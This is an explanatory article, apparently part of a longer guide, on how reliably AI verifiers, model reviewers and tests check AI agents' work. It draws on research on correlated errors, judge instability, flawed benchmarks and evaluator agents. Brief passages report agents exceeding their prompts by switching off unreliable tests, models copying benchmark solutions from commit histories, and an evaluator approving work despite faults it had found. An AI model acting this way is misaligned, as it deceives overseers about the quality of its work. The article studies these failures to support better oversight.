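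| Study | Error rate per model | Overlap if errors were unrelated | Actual overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 32% | 19% | 42% (converted) | 0.39 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | About 8% | 4% | 16.1% | About 0.2 (converted) |

So the 16.1 percent is about four times what chance would produce, even though it looks low. The gap between the studies narrows on a common scale but doesn't disappear. Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent votes, compared with 1.7 at Kohli's correlation.

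The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Kohli's judges read two sentences, so their errors usually came from interpreting the sentences differently from most people. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, but their models had to find easily overlooked evidence scattered through thousands of words. The same model may overlook evidence in one session and notice it in the next. When Peng and colleagues took a majority of five votes from the same model, coding scores rose for five of the six models tested, by 0.3 to 4.3 points.

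The models were also newer than most of Kohli's, though newer models should share more errors, given Kim and colleagues' finding on accuracy. Low overlap between two models doesn't prove that changing the model caused it. The right comparison is with two sessions of one model, whose overlap could also be very low.

### One same-model review and one outside review

Song (2026) made that comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by having three models from other companies review the Claude Opus 4.6 artifacts from the earlier experiment on fresh sessions. The table compares reviews in which each model saw only the artifact. Figures are percentages, averaged over sessions.

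| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

None of the outside models had a significantly different F1 from the fresh Claude session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight model, found fewer errors than Claude, and its recall fell to 20.0 percent when it also received the original request. As a single reviewer, it had no advantage over another session of the agent's own model.

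Using a different model helped when Song combined two reviews. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7 percent), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 percent). The 14-point difference was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 22 points, adjusted p = 0.006). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found only to 58.0 percent.

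The errors the two models found were far from independent. In the pair that Song reports, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were the same. If the errors one model found had been unrelated to those the other found, they would have shared about 24 and found about 96 between them, instead of 85. Changing the model reduced the overlap only modestly. On average, two Claude sessions overlapped by 52 percent in the errors they found, Claude and GPT-5.4 by 46 percent, and Claude and Gemini Flash by 37 percent. Some of that decline may reflect how many errors each model finds.

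### Difference or ability?

The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 tends to miss different kinds of errors from Claude, or because it is a better reviewer. Replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review changes both, and a better reviewer would find more errors even if it tended to miss the same kinds as Claude.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews are a fairer comparison for the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, they found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3, adjusted p = 0.18). The interval includes both no benefit and a ten-point benefit, so the result doesn't show that mixing models is useless either.

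Song's experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it used work from only one model. Researchers would need work from both models, with each model reviewing both sets. If GPT-5.4 reviewed Claude's work better than Claude did, and Claude reviewed GPT-5.4's work better than GPT-5.4 did, the difference between reviewer and author would matter. If GPT-5.4 did better on both sets, ability would be the simpler explanation.

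The size of the 14-point gain is uncertain too. It comes from the first run, in which Claude did unusually well. Across combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and Claude pairs 30.0 to 42.7 percent. The mismatch between English reviews and Korean error descriptions may also have lowered Claude's count, since 20 of its 30 reviews in the first run were in English. When Song repeated the comparison with published data from older models, the mixed pair's catch rate was only 0.5 points higher, which was not significant.

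The results also differed between code and prose. On code, Claude's fresh reviews had an F1 of 40.7 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7 percent. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer also scored higher than every form of same-model review. These results would favour an outside model for the helmet report more than for the Easter function. But each figure comes from only ten artifacts, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

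For now, a team choosing a second model has better reason to look for a capable reviewer than for one from a different company. Some coding tools already offer cross-model review, so it is easy to try. The team can plant errors in its own past work and compare how a second session of the agent's model and an outside model review it, using the same number of reviews for each.

An outside model also raises its own false alarms. Song attributed about 9 percent of the outside reviewers' unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords and nobody checked it by hand, but the mistake is plausible. If the agent used a recent function in a date library to compute Orthodox Easter, a reviewer that had never encountered the function might report it as invented, though running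 the code would show that it exists.

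## What does it mean when the verifier and the agent disagree?

When a verifier fails an agent's work, either the agent or the verifier may have made a mistake, but sometimes neither has. The table gives six possible causes, with examples adapted from the Easter function and the helmet report.

| Cause | Easter function | Helmet report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is wrong | The function always adds 13 days to the Julian date, which is correct only from 1900 to 2099, so it returns 2 May for 2480 instead of 5 May | A sentence applies a figure for children to all cyclists |
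| The verifier is wrong | A test rejects 5 May because it expects every Easter in March or April | The reviewer fails the page for leaving out helmet prices, which the official never asked about |
| The specification allows both readings | The agent returns the Gregorian date and the verifier expects the Julian one | The agent reports the number of head injuries and the verifier expects the number per cyclist |
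| The two had different information | The maintainer asked for Gregorian dates during the session, but the reviewer sees only the original request | The agent read the whole study and the reviewer read only the abstract, which omits the figure |
| The verdict is noise | The reviewer objects to how the function treats year 0 in one run and accepts it in the next | The reviewer finds a source barely authoritative enough in one run and not quite in the next |
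| The matter is one of taste | The reviewer prefers a lookup table to a formula | The reviewer would put the conclusion first |

A disagreement can have more than one cause. A reviewer might fail the helmet sentence, claiming that the study gives 20 percent instead of 30. The sentence is wrong, so the verdict is right, but the finding is a false alarm. A style guide can also turn a matter of taste into a requirement. If the calendar project's guide calls for lookup tables, the reviewer is right to object to a formula.

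### Mistakes on both sides

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that handle phone calls about electricity bills. In a trial run, they had a program and two language models separately make the same 744 checks on 97 calls, such as whether the agent had stated the right amount. One model agreed with the program on 99.1 percent of the checks and the other on 98.9 percent. The team reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the model was right in 7 and the program in 8.

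There were only 15 disagreements, and they were between two verifiers, but neither type of verifier deserved automatic trust. The type of check was a better guide to which one to trust. All the program's mistakes came from interpreting speech, such as when it mistook a spoken postal code for a quantity. The models missed evidence, and in one case a model's verdict didn't fit the passage it had quoted.

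Model reviewers also reject code that works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether solutions to more than 700 small programming tasks met the written requirements. Each task had a correct solution and a faulty one, and the models could not run the code. They often rejected correct solutions, and they made more wrong judgments when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. Jin and Chen suggest that such prompts push models towards finding fault. If so, a long and specific complaint about the Easter function is no better evidence than a plain "no", at least until somebody runs the repair.

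### Different information

This cause is more likely when the reviewer works in a fresh session, because it sees neither the agent's reasoning nor anything the maintainer said after the first message. It may then reject the Easter function over a choice the maintainer made.

The verifier can also be the one with more information. In the main test by Meyer and colleagues, another AI system played the customer and judged at the end of each call whether its request had been met. It judged that 2,072 calls had met its request, but the verifier failed 1,122 of them, or 54.2 percent. The customer could hear an agent say that it had recorded a payment, while the verifier could also check the log of the agent's actions to see whether it had.

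More information helps only if it is correct. When the team audited some of the verdicts, the most common reason for wrongly failing a call was an outdated interruption marker in the call record. Rerunning the verifier on the same faulty record could easily have produced the same mistake.

### Two readings of the same text

Two models can disagree about a finished program because they understood the request differently. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this with 96 documents that set out who may join a clinical trial. One model, the Specifier, turned the numerical conditions in each document into a formal rule. Another, the Implementer, read the same document separately and wrote a program to decide whether a patient is eligible. Both wrote in Dafny, a language with a tool that can prove that a program always satisfies a rule. If the proof succeeded, Maji counted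 the two models as agreeing.

GPT-4.1 mini played both roles in separate sessions. The two sessions agreed on 54 (59.3 percent) of the 91 documents that produced a usable comparison. They extracted incompatible conditions from another 26.4 percent, and in the remaining 14.3 percent one session had conditions that the other lacked. In an earlier version of the experiment, both roles received the same ready-made list of facts, and the proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. So most of the disagreement arose in reading the text, before either session wrote any code.

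In one document, one session required patients to be older than 18 and the other accepted 18-year-olds. A phrase such as "over 18" could be read either way. Longer lists of conditions left more room for such differences, and agreement fell from 78.6 percent for documents with one to three conditions to 15.4 percent for those with eight or more.

However, the 40.7 percent disagreement doesn't measure how ambiguous the documents were, because Maji encouraged different readings by telling the Specifier to read literally and the Implementer to work out the clinical intent. Some differences were also mistakes. For another document, one session required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. Maji had no correct answers to compare with, so the experiment can't show how many disagreements were mistakes rather than reasonable differences.

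Newer models didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna as Specifier and GPT-5.4 mini as Implementer agreed on only 34.4 percent of documents, and 42.7 percent were direct contradictions. This is one pair of models, and the experiment can't show why it did worse.

A verifier can also misread its own instructions. *Fortunate Recall*, a 2026 paper on AI memory systems, used a model as a judge to label answers as correct, wrong, partial or an abstention. It then gave six other models the same rubric and evidence for 100 of the verdicts. By majority vote, they changed 19 of the judge's 24 "partial" labels but only 2 of the other 76. The judge had been using "partial" for any incomplete answer, which wasn't what the rubric meant. The 19 disagreements therefore had the same cause, and a clearer definition might have prevented them.

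### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Developers often try to make a model's verdicts repeatable by fixing its version and setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both and ran four judge models ten times on identical inputs. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the judges chose the better of two answers, and about 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped between runs. The flips were concentrated in close calls. On items where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40 percent.

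The judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts on this set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10 percent. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services run the models, for example small rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but didn't test this.

How often a judge's verdicts change on a rerun also depends on what it has to decide. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an identical comparison of two models of nearly equal strength, 21.2 percent of the results on individual prompts changed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model graded 82 items against rubrics twice and gave 71 of them the same grade both times. Verdicts were steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where the task was narrower. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents that hadn't read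 all the required files had admitted it, left it out or claimed otherwise. Over eight runs, it gave the same verdict every time on 705 of 774 reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time.

An exact rerun may understate the instability, because a small change in wording can also change a verdict. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models label criteria by whether an AI verifier could check them, then reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. Claude Opus changed its label on 33 percent of the criteria that models had disagreed about and 5 percent of those they had all agreed on. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 7 percent.

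Some of Maji's disagreements were probably noise too. When he ran the experiment three times with GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the overall agreement rate barely changed, but only 71.9 percent of documents had the same outcome in all three runs. A stable overall rate can therefore hide many changes in individual verdicts, and a maintainer checking one pull request has only that one verdict. If the verdict stays the same across several reruns, it is unlikely to be noise, but it can still be wrong because a verifier can repeat the same mistake every time.

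### How likely is a flagged output to be wrong?

Before anyone investigates a disagreement, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agent's output is wrong, based on the verifier's catch rate, its false alarm rate, and how often the agent is wrong overall.

Suppose an agent produces 100 pull requests, of which 20 are wrong. The verifier has a catch rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. It flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, for a total of 22:

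share of flagged outputs that are wrong = 14 / (14 + 8) ≈ 64%

The other 78 pull requests pass, and six of them are wrong. A failing verdict therefore raises the chance that a pull request is wrong from 20 to 64 percent, and a passing verdict lowers it to about 8 percent.

In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate:

share of flagged outputs that are wrong = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

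Suppose the same verifier checks a better agent that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Out of 100 outputs, it flags an average of 3.5 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones, so only 27 percent of the flagged outputs are wrong. The verifier is as good as before, but a larger share of its disagreements with the agent are false alarms, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to flag by mistake.

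A failing verdict multiplies the odds that the output is wrong by c / f, which here is 0.70 / 0.10, or 7. For the first agent, the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and rise to 1.75, a probability of 64 percent. For the better agent, they start at 5 to 95 and rise to about 0.37, a probability of 27 percent. With this verifier, a flagged output is more likely wrong than right only if the agent is wrong more than 12.5 percent of the time.

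The verifier's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 to about 2 percent for its failing verdicts to be as reliable for the better agent as they were for the first. Raising the catch rate wouldn't be enough, because if a verifier caught every error but still failed 10 percent of correct work, only 34 percent of its failing verdicts would be right.

Real verifiers can be much worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Even a verifier that combined the best catch rate in VerifierBench, 96.3 percent, with the best false alarm rate, 29.8 percent, would multiply the odds that an output is wrong by only about 3.2 when it failed that output. If 20 percent of the outputs were wrong, fewer than half of its failing verdicts would be correct.

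The starting error rate should be the rate for the work that reaches the verifier. If the agent runs the test suite and fixes every failure before handing over the Easter function, it has already removed many of the errors a reviewer could have caught. A larger share of the reviewer's complaints will then be false alarms, even though the agent's work has improved. The rate also varies by task, and an agent that seldom errs on small calendar fixes may often err when rewriting the whole program.

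The formula only works if each piece of work is clearly right or wrong. If the request can be read two ways, someone has to choose a reading before anyone can count errors. If the verifier fails work over matters of taste, its false alarm rate goes up.

### When the agent improves, its errors change too

The calculation for the better agent assumed that the verifier still caught 70 percent of errors. That may be too high, because *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Each of the 15 models in the study served as a generator, which solved problems, and as a verifier, which judged solutions from all 15. The 4,444 problems covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. A verifier saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, reasoned in writing, and then accepted or rejected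 the solution.

The verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. To make the comparison fair, the team measured catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

Weak models' solutions often had obvious errors, such as contradictory statements. A strong model was more likely to make a mistake early, for example by overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which made the error harder for the verifier to detect. The Easter function could fail in the same way if the agent chose the wrong calendar and kept its code, tests and documentation consistent with it.

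False alarms had a different cause. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own answers were more often wrong on hard problems, which led them to reject correct solutions. On those problems, 39.1 percent of false alarms involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

Verifiers also raised somewhat fewer false alarms about stronger generators' solutions, which partly offsets the lower catch rate. The table shows how the two changes could affect the earlier example. The 17 percent catch rate comes from the Qwen3-32B result, and the 2 percent false alarm rate is an assumption.

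| Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Passed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 70% | 10% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% | 31% | 4.3% |

In all three rows for the better agent, most of the failing verdicts are false alarms. Passing verdicts also become much less informative when the catch rate falls. In the last two rows, a pass lowers the chance of an error only from 5 percent to a little over 4, so the team learns almost nothing about the work that passed.

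A stronger verifier may not solve this. GPT-4o usually judged solutions better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage narrowed when the solutions came from strong generators. In those cases, neither verifier improved the results much. Across all problems, models that solved more of them were also better verifiers, but on the hardest problems, greater ability improved verification little.

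Most of the models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and all are now well behind the leading systems. The main trends also held for reasoning models and one larger open model. The problems had short, definite answers and included no programming, so the size of the drop could be quite different for code that a verifier can run.

### Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence

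A verifier's catch rate depends on which agent made the errors. Suppose a verifier catches 70 percent of errors in general but only 40 percent of a particular agent's, because the two share gaps in their knowledge. If 20 of the agent's 100 outputs are wrong, the verifier passes 12 of them instead of 6. With the same 10 percent false alarm rate, 14 percent of the passed outputs are wrong, up from 8 percent. A team that measured the catch rate on another model's errors would overestimate how reliable the passed outputs are.

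The same problem limits the value of a second reviewer. Take two verifiers that each have a catch rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and look only at outputs that both pass. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the errors, and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the correct work:

share of outputs passed by both that are wrong = (20 × 0.09) / (20 × 0.09 + 80 × 0.81) ≈ 2.7%

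The figure stays at 7.7 percent if the second verifier always makes the same mistakes as the first. It falls to about 4.8 percent if their mistakes correlate at 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine judges.

Agreement also means little if one side copied from the other. In Maji's experiment, one Implementer found no numerical conditions in its document, so its program called the Specifier's rule to get the answer. The proof succeeded, and was bound to, because it compared the rule with itself.

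### Measuring disagreement without a verdict

A verifier can also show disagreement without giving a verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a second model can read the agent's answer and compute how likely each token was. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested whether low probabilities predict errors. The method doesn't require the second model to generate any text or anyone to know the correct answers in advance.

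Their main measure is cross-model perplexity. For an answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p)

Here p is the probability the verifier gave each token, given the question and the earlier tokens. If the verifier gave an answer's two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 1 / 0.1 = 10. Two tokens at 0.9 each would have a perplexity of about 1.1. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gave "1942" a low probability, which correctly marked the answer as suspect.

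Gorbett and Jana compared this score with the answering model's own uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible tokens. A model that is confidently wrong has low uncertainty, so this measure misses the error, but another model might still assign the answer a low probability. The table reports AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one.

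| Test | Pairs in which the verifier's surprise did better | Average AUROC, verifier's surprise | Average AUROC, answering model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 12 of 15 | 0.727 | 0.595 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 of 15 | 0.623 | 0.584 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 5 of 14 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA without a source text | 7 of 15 | 0.750 | 0.779 |

The largest gain came when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's multiple-choice answers. OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.503, no better than guessing, while Qwen's surprise scored 0.896. On the same test, the checker's surprise scored lower than the answering model's own uncertainty for three pairs: Mistral-7B checked by Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B checked by OLMo-7B, and Qwen-0.5B checked by Llama-1B. On school maths, it scored lower for OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B and Qwen-0.5B checked by Llama-1B, and most of its gains for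 other pairs were small.

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the verifier's surprise usually did worse than the answering model's own uncertainty. When the models had a source text, it did better only when the answers came from one of the two smallest models, Gemma-270M and Qwen-0.5B. The worst result came when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B. The verifier's surprise scored 0.421, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions. Gorbett and Jana argue that the signal disappears when the verifier shares the answering model's gaps, which is another case of shared errors.

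For these factual questions, the verifier's uncertainty was sometimes a better signal than its surprise. With a source text, the verifier's uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.743, slightly above the answering model's 0.732. So a team would have to test which signal suits its task before relying on either.

The main advantage of using surprise is that reading an answer takes much less computation than writing a new one. If a team has computation to spare, having the second model answer the question itself may work much better. On school maths, checking whether the two models' answers matched scored 0.898, compared with 0.623 for surprise. On multiple choice, the two methods scored nearly the same.

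All the models were small (270 million to 8 billion parameters), and the verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. The longest answers were 256 tokens, and none were programs. Longer prose would also be harder to check, because the score depends on wording as well as facts. A verifier could rate a correct but unusually worded sentence in the helmet report as more surprising than a fluent false one.

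## How is code checked by running it?

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs someone tries, whereas a model that only reads the program has to work out what it would do. Software teams combine several checks, from ones that take seconds to proofs that few projects attempt. The table lists them roughly in order of strength, with the Easter function as the example.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
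|---|---|---|
| Compiling and type checking | The code is well formed, and the function returns the right kind of value, a date and not a piece of text | Whether it is the right date |
| Existing tests | Whatever the tests covered before the change still works, such as the dates of Western Easter | Everything the change added |
| New tests | The function gives the expected answer in the cases tested, such as 5 May for 2480 | Other years, and whether the expected answers are right |
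| Using the running program | The parts work together, so a user can select Orthodox Easter and see it on the right day | Screens and sequences of clicks that nobody tried |
| Formal proof | The code obeys a stated rule for every input, for example that Easter always falls on a Sunday | Whether the rule covers everything the user wanted |

Compilers and proof tools analyse code without running it, but like tests they apply fixed rules to the code itself. The stronger checks don't make the weaker ones unnecessary. For example, a function for calculating the date of Orthodox Easter that always returned the first Sunday in May would satisfy the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday every year, and would pass a test for 2480. A test for 2025, when Orthodox Easter fell on 20 April, would expose the error.

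### Building the code and running the existing tests

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers asked models to redo 212 changes to open-source projects. They ran the projects' tests, then traced the models' code by hand, using the inputs that had triggered the original bugs. One fault they found was empty patches, which change nothing and so pass every test that the program passed before. They concluded that a high pass rate doesn't guarantee correct code.

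Checking code by running it matters most when nobody looks closely at each change. Spotify uses agents to make routine changes across thousands of software components, and its *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025) ranks the ways they fail. If an agent produces no pull request, an engineer can make the change by hand. If the pull request fails the automated build and tests, an engineer has to decide whether the half-broken code is worth finishing. The worst case is a pull request that passes every automated check but does the wrong thing, because reviewers have trouble spotting it among so many others.

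Spotify gives the agent a single tool for checking its work. The tool has several verifiers and chooses which to run based on the contents of the repository. For example, a top-level file called pom.xml means the project uses Maven, a build tool for Java, so the tool runs the Maven verifier. The agent has no information about which verifiers exist or how they work. It gets back a short success message or the few relevant error messages, so it doesn't have to read long build logs.

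The agent can call this tool at any time, and the system runs all the relevant verifiers again before it opens a pull request. If any of them fails, the system doesn't open the pull request and shows the user an error. A pass is little evidence that the code works on other kinds of machine. When Spotify published the post, its verifiers ran only on one type of Linux computer, so they couldn't check its iPhone apps.

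Builds and tests also didn't stop agents from doing more than the prompt asked, such as reorganising unrelated code or switching off unreliable tests. Spotify therefore added a language model judge that compares the diff with the original prompt after the other verifiers finish. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those, which left about one session in eight with an unresolved veto.

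Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many vetoes were false alarms. The recovery rate doesn't show this either, because an agent that removed a necessary change to satisfy the judge would also count as recovered.

### New tests that repeat a misreading

The calendar project has no tests for Orthodox Easter yet, so someone has to write them. If the agent does, the tests can contain the same error as the code.

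The faulty function that always adds 13 days to the Julian date returns 2 May for 2480 instead of 5 May. If the agent calculates the test's expected answer the same way, it also gets 2 May, and the function passes. A test for 2024 would not reveal the error, because 13 days is correct for that year. Comparing the function's results with a published table of feast dates that runs far enough ahead would reveal it, because the table's dates don't come from the agent's formula.

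Choosing the wrong calendar is harder to detect. If the maintainer wanted Julian dates, the agent could write a hundred tests from a reliable Gregorian table, and its Gregorian function would pass them all. Only the maintainer, or something the maintainer wrote, can show that the tests use the wrong calendar. A separate session that writes tests from the request alone might choose the other calendar, and the failing tests would then alert the maintainer to the ambiguity.

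A fuller specification helps, but *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that writing a correct one still requires a human, and warns that people easily mistake a passing test suite for proof.

Yin and colleagues observed agents repeating their own assumptions when writing checking programs for VerifierBench. On the 47 coding tasks, the programs rejected an average of 90.6 percent of the wrong patches but accepted only 40.2 percent of the right ones. Among the 19 models, Kimi K3's programs accepted 79.5 percent of the right patches, while GPT-5.1's accepted none.

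Most of the false alarms came from programs that failed every solution to their task, right or wrong. In detailed records for nine of the models, covering all types of task, these programs accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the right solutions rejected. Such a program catches every faulty solution, so a team that tried it only on faulty code would think it excellent.

One of the coding tasks concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program that rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The task didn't prohibit such edits, and the reference solution made one, so the program rejected the reference solution and three superficial variants of it. GPT-6 Astra had tried the program on its own correct fix, but that fix was in a different file, so the trial passed without exposing the unnecessary rule.

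The agent that wrote the banking program that rejected all nine correct solutions never saw its program accept any solution. Its trial solution failed because the agent had used up its allowance of test runs. The agent submitted the program anyway and acknowledged that the trial was incomplete.

Yin and colleagues suggest trying a checker on a correct solution, another correct solution that differs in a way the task permits, and one that breaks a single requirement. They haven't measured how much this helps. For the Easter function, the maintainer could run the new tests on a version that uses a formula and one that uses a lookup table. If the tests accept only the formula, they are checking how the function works rather than what it returns.

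### Faulty tests written by people

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check the agent's patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others already passed and must still pass. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to remove those whose tests would reject correct fixes.

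Many such problems got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests demanded particular details of the implementation. For Pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct solution with any other name failed before the tests could run.
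- In 18.8 percent, the tests covered things that the description didn't mention. One description for SymPy, a mathematics library, reported a single bug, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full benchmark, and some of the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may be faulty too. The research group Epoch AI gave a lower estimate, that 5 to 10 percent of the full benchmark is flawed.

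OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1 percent).

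*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checks the whole benchmark and classes 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable. OpenAI's figures may be higher mostly because they also include tasks whose tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1 percent of the tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23 and 25 percent.

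Broken tests can also make a pass misleading. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 72.6 percent, so these models must have passed some broken tasks too. Weak tests could explain part of this, and models may also have found or remembered the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

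On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem's description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from Django's release notes.

OpenAI traces many of these faults to the way the benchmarks reuse tests. Developers wrote the tests to check a particular change, often after a long discussion, and the benchmarks apply them to solutions by others who never saw that discussion. An agent in an ordinary project can usually read the tests and would notice that they require `get_annotation`, so it should get fewer such false alarms. But it can also write its code to pass a test that is wrong.

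A failing test therefore needs a diagnosis before anyone changes the code. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts tests that fail on a reference program by cause. If the test requires something that the specification doesn't, the test is at fault. If the specification is unclear or misleading, it needs rewriting. If the test never reached the program, or failed because the test machine had no network connection, the failure isn't evidence about the test or the specification.

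### An agent that uses the program

Parts of a program can pass their own tests and still fail when combined. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one agent builds a web application and another tests it as a user would.

The system has three Claude agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, but leaves out the technical details because a mistake in them would spread to everything that follows. The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. The two exchange files until they agree on the criteria. One sprint, which produced a level editor for a game, had 27 criteria.

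The generator reviews its own work at the end of the sprint and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It clicks through the features, sends requests to the server and inspects the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a minimum score. If any score falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults.

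The engineer who designed the three-agent system compared it with a single agent by giving each a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its games were unplayable because the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a game that worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

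This result comes from one request and was judged by the system's designer. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the planner had also turned the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, and a single agent with 20 times the budget might have found the broken controls itself. The evaluator had its own role and evidence, but it wasn't fully independent, because it was another Claude model and relied on the planner's interpretation of the request.

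In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then decided they weren't important and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appear only in unusual situations. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in features that users reach only through several other screens.

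When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application after the build instead of after each feature. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for a better agent, since the verifier costs as much as before but has fewer errors to find.

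The evaluator was still useful on harder tasks. During a run to build a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, a bug that checking only for the button's existence would have missed. The evaluator couldn't judge the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

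### Proofs about code and about reasoning

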